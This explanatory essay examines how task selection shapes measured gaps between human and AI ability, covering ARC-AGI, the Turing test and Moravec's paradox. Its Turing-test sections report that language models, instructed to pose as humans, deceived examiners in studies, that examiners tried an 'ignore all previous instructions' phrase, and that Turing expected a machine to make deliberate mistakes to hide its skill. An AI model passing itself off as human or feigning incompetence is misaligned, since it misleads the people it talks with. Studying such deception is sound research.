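# Gaps between human and AI ability that appear when tasks are selected, and whether they measure intelligence

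## What a capability gap is and how the choice of tasks changes it

People and AI systems are good at different things. A chess program can beat every living player but have no way of learning English, which a child can learn. A capability gap is the difference between human and AI performance on a stated set of tasks under stated conditions. Researchers usually measure it by giving people and AI systems the same benchmark, which is a fixed collection of problems with a scoring rule.

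Some researchers treat the gap on tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI as a measure of how far AI is from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly an AI with the whole range of human mental ability. Others answer that such gaps show only that two kinds of mind differ, or that the test's writer looked for tasks that would produce a gap. Much of this disagreement depends on which tasks are included in the comparison.

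### The average gap

A comparison needs a list of tasks and a decision about how much each one counts. Together these make up the task distribution, D. If h(t) is the human score on task t, a(t) the AI score, and D(t) the share of the test that t makes up, then the average gap is

G(D) = Σ D(t) × [h(t) − a(t)],

the mean over the tasks of human score minus AI score. A positive number means that people lead, a negative one that the AI leads.

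Suppose a person scores 90 on tasks of type A and 30 on tasks of type B, while an AI scores 40 and 95. On a test with 80% type A tasks, the person averages 78 and the AI 51, so the person leads by 27 points. With 80% type B tasks, the person averages 42 and the AI 84, so the AI leads by 42 points, though neither one's abilities have changed. They tie when type A makes up about 57% of the test. A result that comes from the choice of tasks rather than the abilities being compared is called a selection effect.

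Real data show much the same pattern. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that AI outscored people by an average of 19.0 percentage points across several existing datasets, which makes G(D) −19.0. AI's lead was 31.9 points on Big-Bench, a broad collection of language tasks, but people led by 1.7 points on a dataset called Hidden Agenda. A researcher who used only Hidden Agenda would have reported rough parity. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, both people and AI scored below 20%, so the gap could not have been large.

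The largest gap on any single task is a different quantity from G(D). In the two-task example, the person's largest lead is 50 points whatever the proportions, as long as the test includes type A. The claim that some gap exists is weaker still, because a single task is enough to make it true. If an AI leads by 20 points on 999 of 1,000 equally weighted kinds of task and trails by 80 on the last, it leads by 19.9 points on average. The largest human lead is still 80 points, and it is true that a gap remains. Adding a new task can raise the largest human lead or leave it unchanged but can never lower it, while the average can move either way.

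Definitions of AGI tend to assume, without saying so, which distribution of tasks is the right one. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, which refers to most economically valuable work, with Google's, which refers to most cognitive tasks. A puzzle that nobody would pay anyone to solve has almost no weight under OpenAI's definition but may have a good deal under Google's. Some theorists try to avoid choosing a distribution by averaging over every computable task, but they still have to choose the weights.

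According to Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, most AI benchmarks rest on the unstated theory that a model's capability is its average performance over the distribution of questions. Item response theory, an alternative from educational testing, treats ability as a hidden quantity that makes right answers more or less likely, and allows some questions to carry more information about it than others. Two models with equal accuracy can then receive different ability estimates because they missed different questions.

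### Skill and the ability to learn

Intelligence might mean skill, judged by how many things a system does well, or the ability to learn, judged by how quickly it picks up something it has never done. Many arguments about capability gaps are really about which of these definitions to use.

In an interview for Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*, Greg Kamradt argued for judging intelligence by learning. Programs beat people at chess and Go, he said, but those programs cannot learn English. Kamradt is president of the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests begun by the AI researcher François Chollet. As Fletcher and Khan summarise it, Chollet distrusts skill as a measure because developers with enough examples of a task, or enough engineering aimed at it, can get a high score out of a system that generalises poorly to anything else. His formal theory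 builds on this point and defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. ARC Prize argues that if an AI has task-specific knowledge that people taking the same test lack, its score measures how clever the developer was.

In the two-task example, suppose developers had trained the AI on a million problems of type B, while the person first saw type B that morning. The AI's 65-point lead on those tasks would still be a valid measure of skill, and an employer with type B work to do should hire the AI. But the lead would be weak evidence about how well either of them learns. A type of task new to both, with a few worked examples to study first, would provide better evidence. Kamradt describes the ARC puzzles in roughly this way, saying that each one teaches a small skill and then requires the solver to use it.

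The choice of tasks still matters, however, because somebody has to decide which new things the test-takers will learn, and a score on unfamiliar tasks is still an average over some distribution. It is also hard to say what counts as unfamiliar. Adults have spent decades looking at objects and patterns and playing games, so they may find much of a new puzzle familiar, although Kamradt holds that people have hardly any training data beyond what evolution gave them. Chollet tries to deal with this by making tests that rely only on a small stock of basic knowledge that all people share.

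### Where the two scores come from

So far we have treated h(t) and a(t) as plain numbers, but each depends on decisions made by the testers. Four of those decisions matter often enough to have names.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers had to justify tests of things they could not observe directly, such as personality. It matters for AI because, as Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, people care much more about whether a system can do mathematics than about how well it does on a particular mathematics benchmark. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition that students sit without calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep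 the arithmetic easy. A benchmark made of AIME questions therefore would not predict performance on larger numbers, and Bean and colleagues wrote that language models struggle with those.

On their account, the questions on any benchmark are a sample from a much larger set of possible questions, so someone always chooses D, often casually. In their review of 445 benchmarks, at least 27% took some or all of their items from readily available data, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

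The human baseline is the human score that researchers compare with the AI's. For ARC-AGI-2, the second of the ARC puzzle sets, ARC Prize (2025) published two baselines from the same puzzles, 100% for a "human panel" and 60% for the average person. The panel scores higher because it gets credit for any puzzle that at least two people solved, and different people miss different puzzles. An AI that scored 80% would be 20 points below the panel and 20 points above the average person.

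There are other ways to choose the humans for comparison. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the AI. A sample of the whole population would set a lower bar because, as *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out, it would include babies and people with age-related cognitive decline. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, sets a higher bar by having at least two experts attempt each task and using the best attempt as the baseline. This baseline tends to rise with the number of experts. None of these choices is a mistake, but a gap means little until the reader knows which one produced it. For this reason, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, requires developers to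 state how many people took part, what their qualifications were and how they were recruited.

The harness is the software that sets a model's memory, tools and instructions during a test. A model that has to multiply two twenty-digit numbers may fail if the harness lets it write only text, and succeed if the harness includes a calculator. The gap between the model and a human with a calculator then depends on how the harness was set up. One remedy is to give the human and the model the same tools. In *TasteVal*, the human experts delegated their coding to the same AI agent that the models used, under the same limits on time and computing power, so that slow programming would not be mistaken for poor judgement.

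Jo and Wilson write the general problem as an equation. A model's observed score on a question is the sum of its ability on that question, random error, and shifts caused by the phrasing, the surrounding context, and settings such as how much randomness the model's output has. Adding questions reduces the random error but not a shift from a setting that stays the same throughout the test, so a longer test gives a more precise score that is still off by that shift.

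A test is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates systems. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure this with an index. They divide the difference between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that difference to get a ratio R, then compute exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the difference is small relative to its standard error. Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 96% and the fifth-best 94%. Their formula uses the square root of the number of questions, 20 instead of 400, so that very large tests do not dominate the analysis. The standard error is then about 7 points, R about 0.29 and the index about 0.92, which falls in their highest band. A high index can also mean that models cluster at a low score, which they call stagnation. Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 showed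 saturation.

Reaching human level is different from saturating a test, since models can pass the human score and still differ a good deal from one another. Saturation stops the measured capability gap from changing. If people score 95% on a test whose flawed questions cap scores at 97%, the AI's lead cannot exceed 2 points, however much the AI improves.

### The criterion of no remaining gap

The claim examined here is that general intelligence has arrived when nobody can find a task that people can do and AI cannot. ARC Prize defines AGI using a version of this claim. It describes the gap as the set of tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI, and AGI as the point at which that set is empty. Chollet had said much the same in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), writing that we will know AGI is here when inventing such tasks becomes "simply impossible".

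The criterion is attractive because it requires no theory of what intelligence is, and anyone can refute a premature announcement of AGI with one good counterexample. A system also cannot meet it just by passing a fixed test. When OpenAI's o3 model did very well on the first set of ARC puzzles, Chollet praised the result but denied that o3 was AGI, because it still failed at some very easy tasks. ARC Prize defends using people as the standard by arguing that the human mind is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible.

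The test shows more when no gap remains than when one does, though. If no gap remains, AI can do every task that people can, and it is hard to see what more anyone could require before granting that its intelligence is as general as ours. If a gap does remain, people can do at least one task that AI can't. That doesn't show how many such tasks there are, how much they matter, or anything about G(D), which may favour the AI by a wide margin. A blind person fails every task that needs sight, and nobody concludes that blind people lack general intelligence. AI can also do some tasks that people can't, so if one missing task were enough to disprove generality, people would lack general intelligence too.

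Kamradt nevertheless asserts the converse in the Scientific American interview, that we do not have AGI as long as anyone can find problems that humans can do and AI cannot. This is true if AGI is defined as an AI that covers every human ability. Someone who defines AGI as broad competence, or as a high average over some sensible distribution of tasks, can reject the claim, and no puzzle result could settle a disagreement about the definition.

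A better argument for taking a remaining gap seriously is about learning. A system that learned as efficiently as a person would pick up, after a few examples, anything that ordinary people pick up after a few examples. If it keeps failing at such a task, that is evidence that its learning is deficient, and the deficiency should show up on other tasks too. The argument seems sound, but the failure isn't proof, and its strength as evidence depends on how well other explanations can be ruled out. The test harness may have withheld something the human test-takers could see, or the format may have been familiar to them and unfamiliar to the model. Even if these explanations were ruled out, the failure wouldn't show how large the deficiency is.

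The wording of the criterion also matters. If "people" means humanity as a whole, the AI must match the best violinist, the best surgeon and the best number theorist, which no individual has ever done. Chollet's version is much less demanding, since it covers only tasks that are easy for regular people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the third test in the ARC series, instead requires the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. An AI that mastered every human task but needed ten times as much practice as a human would satisfy the criterion of no remaining gap but fail this one.

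If "nobody can find" such a task, the reason may be that none exists, or that the searchers ran out of ideas or money. People who do find such tasks have usually looked where AI is already known to be weak, so the tasks they find are far from a random sample.

### The AI effect

Complaints that the standard for machine intelligence keeps moving are much older than these tests. *The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025) quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck's observation that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, a chorus of critics answered "but that's not thinking". This habit is called the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler gave the best-known version of the idea in about 1970, when he said, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." In *CV*, Tesler complains that people usually misquote this as a remark about *artificial*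 intelligence, when he was talking about intelligence itself. Many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they think whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else.

The criterion of no remaining gap differs from the AI effect, although its tests also change as AI systems improve. ARC Prize has replaced its test twice, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes the remaining gap as "definitionally a moving target". But the criterion states in advance what would count, whereas Krašovec stresses that in the AI effect, people always deny that a task needs intelligence after a machine has succeeded at it. The criterion also has an end point, at least in principle, because its defenders have to concede if the tasks run out. Tesler's line, taken as a definition, has no such end point, because each success by a machine removes one more thing from the list of what intelligence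 is. Supporters of the criterion can also give machines credit for past successes. Chollet called o3's score on the first ARC puzzles a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, while the critics McCorduck describes would have denied that it showed intelligence.

People sometimes change their minds in good faith about what a task shows after a machine succeeds at it. Before chess programs existed, it was reasonable to think that anything able to play master-level chess could also do many other things. The programs showed that this was false, so people who then stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence were responding to new evidence about chess.

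Krašovec also objects that anyone who makes human intelligence the measure of all intelligence will see every difference between people and machines as a shortfall in the machines. This objection applies to the criterion as well, which counts the tasks that people can do and AI cannot but leaves out the tasks that only AI can do. That may be reasonable for finding out when machines can do everything we can, but it is much less reasonable for measuring how intelligent they are in the meantime.

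## The Turing test and questions that only a human-like mind can answer

In the Turing test, a machine tries to pass as a person in a typed conversation. An examiner makes up the questions during the conversation instead of using a set list of tasks, and succeeds by finding any difference between the machine and a person. The criterion of no remaining gap counts only tasks at which people do better, but a machine can also fail the Turing test by doing better than people. For example, an examiner could identify a machine because it multiplies ten-digit numbers instantly or because it cannot follow a joke.

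### Turing's game and his own objection to it

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss. He started from a party game in which an examiner exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the examiner and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the examiner would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Most later versions ask the examiner to tell a machine from a person of either sex.

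Typed answers hide the respondents' looks and voices, which Turing considered irrelevant to thinking. The examiner may ask about anything else, and Turing's examples include a sum, a chess problem and a request for a sonnet. The examiner therefore chooses the task distribution D during the test and can change it after every answer. A good examiner will keep asking about whatever seems to distinguish the two respondents, so the test is closer to a search for the largest difference between them than to a measurement of the average difference.

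Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average examiner would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this forecast was separate from his criterion for passing the test, although people often treat the figure as the pass mark. The criterion was the comparison with the game between the man and the woman.

Turing saw that the imitation game might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would do badly because his slow, inaccurate arithmetic would give him away, but nobody would conclude that he could not think. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking "but which is very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well anyway. This answer covers only machines that pass. A machine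 could think and still fail, so we can't conclude from a failure that it doesn't think.

Turing expected a successful machine to hide some of its abilities, for example by making deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. In his sample dialogue, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and gives an answer that is wrong by 100.

### French's seagulls and teddy bears

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Robert French (1990) agreed with Turing that anything able to pass the test would have to be intelligent. But he argued that the test was almost useless, because only something that had lived as a human could pass it.

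His argument begins on an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flying. They reject moving through the air, because a thrown pebble does that, and staying up, because clouds and balloons do that. They settle for a test in which they watch a seagull on one radar screen and an inventor's machine on another, run any experiments they like, and certify that the machine flies if they can never tell which is which. Anything that passes certainly flies, but helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds would all fail, so the test only detects flying like a seagull.

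To show that the Turing test has the same fault, French proposed "subcognitive" questions, which draw on unconscious associations and would separate people from other minds without measuring intelligence. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". An examiner could time a sample of people on many such pairs the day before the test, give both witnesses the same task, and pick the one whose times were closer to the average as the human. French argued that a machine could match those times only if its concepts were linked as strongly as ours, and that the strengths of our links come from a lifetime of human experience.

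A critic might call reaction times unfair, so French turned to questions in plain words. He asked how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, and "Flugly" as the name of a child's teddy bear or a glamorous film star. Most people in one culture would give similar ratings, such as that Flugly suits the bear but not the star, though they might struggle to explain why and could not have looked the words up. French got the same effect with ordinary words by asking for ratings of dry leaves as hiding places and purses as weapons.

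The critic could try to ban these questions as well. French replied that any serious test of intelligence has to cover abilities like drawing analogies and sorting things into categories, which depend on the same associations. If the questions have to stay, and only someone who has lived a human life answers them as people do, then a careful examiner will identify every machine that hasn't lived one, however intelligent it is.

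The same would happen to some people. French imagined a man with eyes on his knees, who would have unusual associations with long trousers and bicycles. An examiner could pick him out from his answers without learning anything about his intelligence. French (2000) later accepted, in *Peeking behind the screen*, that perfectly intelligent people from other cultures would fail too. He also showed that typed questions can reveal whether the respondent has a human body. If you press your palms together and fold down only the two middle fingers, you cannot separate your ring fingers. A machine without hands would need a detailed theory of hand muscles to predict this.

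French made two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that an intelligent machine can fail the Turing test because its mind is unlike ours. This seems right, and it follows almost directly from the rules, since any difference the examiner finds counts against the machine. The same thing could happen in a test between machines. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a version in which one AI model must convince a second model that they are of the same type, and a model could fail that while being the more capable of the two. French's second claim is a prediction that no machine without a human-like life could pass, and this depends on whether a machine can pick up our associations in some other way.

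### Replies to French

A machine might be able to answer such questions by drawing on text. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, tested some of French's questions on a program that used a search engine covering about 350 million web pages. To rate radios as musical instruments, the program counted the pages where "radios" appeared close to "musical instruments" and divided by the number of pages that mentioned radios. It did the same for coconut shells and banana peels, then rescaled the results to run from 1 to 10. Coconut shells got 10, radios 4 and banana peels 1. Flugly got 10 as a name for a teddy bear and 1 as a name for a film star.

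The evidence was thin. Turney turned each question into a search by hand and checked the answers only with an informal survey. The film star's rating rested on a single page about a milk advertisement, which matched because the program searched for words beginning with "Flu" and found "Fluid". Still, the experiment made it plausible that people write down enough of their associations for a machine without a body to recover them. Turney rejected French's prediction but agreed that the test was too strong, since a truly alien intellect would certainly fail it.

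Defenders of the test can accept the seagull story and reply that nobody claimed passing was necessary for intelligence, only that it was sufficient evidence of it. French's review *The Turing Test* (2000) credits Moor with a similar view, that a pass would be good inductive evidence that a machine thinks. French answered with a test for strength that requires people to lift a 5,000-pound rock with their bare hands. Anyone who succeeded would be strong, but nobody ever will, so the test doesn't help find strong people. This was a good answer while no machine could pass the Turing test, but it is much weaker once some do.

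Others doubted that passing the test was enough to show thinking. Gunderson objected that playing the imitation game is a single skill, while thinking is a general ability. Stevenson replied that the game requires a very large range of other abilities, but this reply depends on examiners testing that range.

Another proposal was to limit what examiners may ask. The Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs that began in 1991, at first confined questions to set topics, banned trick questions and excluded computer scientists as judges. French thought nobody could define the boundary of a topic. Asking whether Ronald Reagan wore a shirt when he met Mikhail Gorbachev looks like a trick question, but the same question about Gandhi meeting Churchill is a fair one about international politics, because Gandhi went shirtless to make a political point. Limits also let the organisers choose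 D instead of the examiner, and they can make the test as easy as they like by narrowing D.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Large language models, which learn to produce language from huge amounts of text, eventually provided a test of French's prediction. Jones and Bergen (2025) reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that two of these models passed the three-party version, in which the examiner talks to a machine and a person at the same time. Examiners had identified older language models as machines in such tests more than 90% of the time.

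The full account, Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), describes a study of 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as examiner and four as the human witness. The examiner had two chat windows and up to five minutes to decide which witness was human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

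The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules. The researchers told each language model to convince the examiner that it was human, and gave it useful facts such as recent news. In some games they also told GPT-4.5 or LLaMa to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. A system's win rate is the share of its games in which the examiner took it for the human, so random guessing would give a win rate of 50%.

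| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona prompt, which is part of the harness, doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Jones and Bergen had picked it after trying five prompts on seven models, so the top two rows show what the models could do with a well-chosen prompt. Bergen suggested in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so on their own.

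GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test by being chosen as the human in 73% of games. Examiners who could not tell it from a person would have chosen it about half the time. They were responding to a real difference but drawing the wrong conclusion from it, and reversing every verdict would have given the right answer in 73% of games. Jones and Bergen explain that examiners compare each witness with their own idea of a person, and the model often fitted that idea better than the person did. They add that some people would probably also beat other people at this game.

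The examiners could ask anything, but they made small talk in 61% of games and asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in 50%. Only 12% of games included the questions about knowledge and reasoning that Turing had in mind. Examiners were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few of them tried either. Questions about human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because the models' training text is full of descriptions of such experiences, which is roughly what Turney would have expected. French's own procedure would be a stricter test, because these examiners had no survey results to compare the answers with.

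Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. This clue helps an examiner identify the machine, but it is misleading as evidence about intelligence, because the machine loses for knowing more. Some examiners even judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

### Longer conversations and better-informed examiners

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and conversations that always lasted 15 minutes. In 396 games, GPT-5 with the persona prompt won 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. The extra time did not help examiners identify the person.

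People do somewhat better in other formats. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants who compared a real group discussion with an AI-generated one picked the real one 61% of the time, and the length of the discussion made no significant difference. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), examiners talked to one witness at a time. The examiners judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of conversations, but they judged real people to be human more often. A score near 50% in this format is therefore weaker evidence that examiners can't tell the two apart than the same score when they compare the two directly.

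The longest conversations come from a Finnish study, *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), which ran 36 games in Finnish with no time limit, each lasting 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. They asked the model to write its own persona prompt. They also had it match the length of the human's answers, which removed one possible clue. The examiners were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. With so few games, their true accuracy could still be nearly two-thirds.

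Half of these examiners began by judging the language, most often by looking for colloquial Finnish. Judgements based on language were wrong more often than right, so many examiners would have done better to ignore it. Judgements based on what language models are known to be good or bad at were right most often, although there were only 24 of them.

Expert examiners might do better still. Jones and Bergen found that people who said they knew more about language models were no more accurate, but they did not recruit specialists in AI or psychology, which they suggest as a next step. Segersven and Henttonen describe the closest attempt so far, a 2025 test among rock climbers. The model got the facts and slang of climbing right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. French would have predicted this, and a person who had only read about climbing might well have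 the same trouble. In an earlier study without machines, even second-generation Finnish Somalis raised in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns, and that difficulty is not a measure of their intelligence.

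## Moravec's paradox and which tasks get noticed

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that everyday physical tasks, such as walking across a room or picking up a cup, are harder to automate than chess or algebra. These tasks are the best-known examples of things that people do easily and machines do badly, but the Turing test can't include them because it uses typed messages. People use the paradox to predict what AI will do next, and sometimes to argue about intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), for example, treats it as fact and concludes that the generality of human intelligence is an illusion.

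### Moravec's claim and his explanation

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes the passage and disputes the paradox in his essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026).

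Moravec was comparing two groups of tasks. Popular use has turned his remark into a general rule that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI, and vice versa. A weaker version is only that we can infer little about a task's difficulty for AI from its difficulty for people. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors had been sensing and moving for about a billion years by his estimate, and natural selection kept improving the parts of the brain that do this work. Those parts operate unconsciously, so we don't notice how much they do. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so selection has had little time to improve it, and we do it slowly and with effort. Moravec wrote that it is "not all that intrinsically difficult; it just seems so when we do it". On this account, engineers can match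 human arithmetic more easily than human vision because the brain is poorly designed for arithmetic. If this is right, how hard a task feels is a bad guide to how much computation it needs.

### The tasks that nobody mentions

According to Narayanan, nobody has tested the general rule, and anyone who tried would first have to decide which tasks to include. He sorts tasks by whether they are easy or hard for people and for AI, and most of the examples in this table are his.

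| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Playing tic-tac-toe; judging how bright an image is | Playing football; folding laundry |
| Hard for people | Searching the web; playing chess; multiplying ten-digit numbers | Predicting stock prices; identifying hit songs; reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers solve thousands of problems like tic-tac-toe every day, and nobody notices. Serious researchers mostly avoid problems like predicting stock prices because they make no progress on them. Football attracts researchers because people show that it can be done, and web search attracts investment because it is so useful. If we look only at tasks like football and web search, whatever is hard for people will seem easy for AI, and the reverse. Memory probably has the same effect, since nobody remembers being told that a computer can add 2 and 3.

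To see how strong this selection effect could be, suppose a complete list had 4,000 tasks, of which 1,500 were easy for both people and AI, 1,500 were hard for both, 500 were easy only for people and 500 were easy only for AI. The correlation between the two kinds of difficulty, on a scale from −1 to 1, would be 0.5, so a task that was hard for people would usually be hard for AI as well. Someone who noticed only the 1,000 tasks on which people and AI differ would find a correlation of −1. Someone who also noticed one in twenty of the other 3,000 tasks would still find a correlation of −0.74.

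The general rule therefore doesn't follow from the usual examples. But this doesn't show that the true correlation is positive, because there is no natural way to count tasks. Tic-tac-toe could be one task, or each board position could be a separate one. Moravec's original comparison, that perception and movement are harder to automate than reasoning, could also still be true however many dull tasks there are.

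Narayanan has a separate argument against that comparison. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec, such as STRIPS from the 1970s, solved problems like how to stack blocks in small worlds with fully specified rules, and they failed outside those worlds. Reasoning about the real world takes common sense, which believers in the paradox list as hard for AI, so there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning for a machine to acquire on its own. Narayanan thinks it matters more whether the domain is closed or open, and whether the machine can check its answers. A chess program can play millions of games and find out who won each one, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments.

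### The argument from computation and evolution

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024), an essay for the research group Epoch AI, gives the best defence of the paradox. It starts by estimating the brain's computing power. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires between 1 and 100 times a second. If each firing counts as roughly one arithmetic operation, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, similar to a single H100, a chip used for AI. Over a billion seconds, or about the first 30 years of life, this comes to between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations. Leading AI systems use at least as much computation and far more data. If their algorithms were as good as the brain's, they should already be superhuman, so the brain must have better algorithms for at least some tasks.

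The genome is too small for evolution to have written our skills into it directly. At one byte per synapse, the brain holds about 100 terabytes of information, while the genome's 3 billion base pairs hold less than one gigabyte. The genome has room for the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, but each person has to learn the rest. This corrects Moravec, who wrote as though a billion years of experience were stored in the brain itself.

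Erdil expects the brain's advantage to be largest for skills that are old and that greatly affected survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, while abstract reasoning is too new. Communication is old, but being good at it is not much use when everyone around you is bad at it, so selection did little to improve it until recently. That would explain why computers exchange information so much faster than we do, which Moravec's simpler argument from age cannot explain.

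The essay also proposes estimating how much evolution has improved a skill from how much people differ in it, without looking at AI. When selection has worked on a skill for a long time, nearly everyone is good at it, and we tend to call it easy. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as other people's. Erdil therefore predicts that AI will take over a task sooner if the best people are much better at it than the typical person after the same amount of training.

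This would make the paradox testable, but the measure's prediction for "movement" depends on which task represents it. People vary little at walking but enormously at gymnastics. A reader commented on the essay that Olympic gymnasts move far better than almost anyone else could with any amount of training.

### Household robots in 2026

Robots still do housework badly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put their success rate at 12% on real household tasks, against 89.4% on RLBench, a simulated test of handling objects. Neither figure measures robots in actual homes, so the word "real" is misleading. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the 12% to the top team's score on BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of household activities, where a robot succeeded only if it completed the whole task. The score appears to come from a 2025 contest that Myers (2025),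 in *BEHAVIOR Challenge Charts the Way Forward for Domestic Robotics*, describes as 50 domestic tasks in a detailed simulation.

Later reports on physical robots also suggest that housework remains hard for them. In August 2026, CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) described a pilot that let up to 1,000 San Francisco households hire a humanoid robot for $30 an hour to vacuum, wipe counters and take out the rubbish. Experts told CBS that wider adoption would take years. According to The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), published in October, no robot could reliably do the whole laundry, from carrying the basket to ironing.

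The same article reports that a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. This fits poorly with Moravec's paradox, because running is one of our oldest skills. The article's explanation is that a track is predictable, whereas a shirt may be inside out or tangled in a towel, and changes shape as soon as the robot lifts a corner. That seems closer to Narayanan's division between closed and open domains than to a division between thought and movement.

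Part of the gap may have little to do with intelligence. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, notes that a human hand can bend in about two dozen ways and has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands match it in one of these respects, but none combines its flexibility, sensitivity, strength and durability. A person wearing thick gloves would also fold shirts badly. Robots also have no training data comparable to the huge stock of text that language models learned from. Newman still considers part of the problem mental, because a robot has to make sense of a cluttered room and change its plan when a bolt sticks or a child runs in. He warns against judging robots by demonstration videos, which may show the one success in a hundred attempts.

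By contrast, the best models match or exceed people at competition mathematics, though they lag at telling the time, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). During 2026, AI systems also solved well-known open problems in research mathematics. This fits Moravec's explanation, which would lead us to expect AI to prove theorems before it could do laundry. But mathematics has fully specified rules and a computer can check a proof, so the success fits Narayanan's explanation just as well.

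### The paradox as a prediction

For most of the history of AI, computers found image recognition harder than arithmetic, as the paradox predicts. Erdil points out that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but did not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. Around 2012, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, sharply improved object recognition. Anyone who took the popular rule to mean that vision would stay hard was wrong, and the rule could not be used to predict when the change would come.

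Moravec's own forecasts were more accurate than the paradox named after him, because he tied progress to hardware. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, expected a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade to make reptile-like senses and movement possible. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. Narayanan agrees that deep learning had to wait for graphics chips, although its main ideas date from the 1980s. If Erdil's estimate for the H100 is right, the 1998 forecast was close, except on price. Robots' trouble with laundry shows that this much computing power was not enough by itself.

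Language fits less well. Nearly every child learns to talk, so by the popular rule conversation should be hard for machines, but it has been one of the things AI does best since ChatGPT was released in 2022. Erdil argues that fluent chatbots arrived before household robots because language evolved recently. This is reasonable, but he wrote it two years after ChatGPT. If chatbots had failed, someone could have explained that too, by saying that almost everyone speaks fluently and that low variation is the mark of a highly evolved skill.

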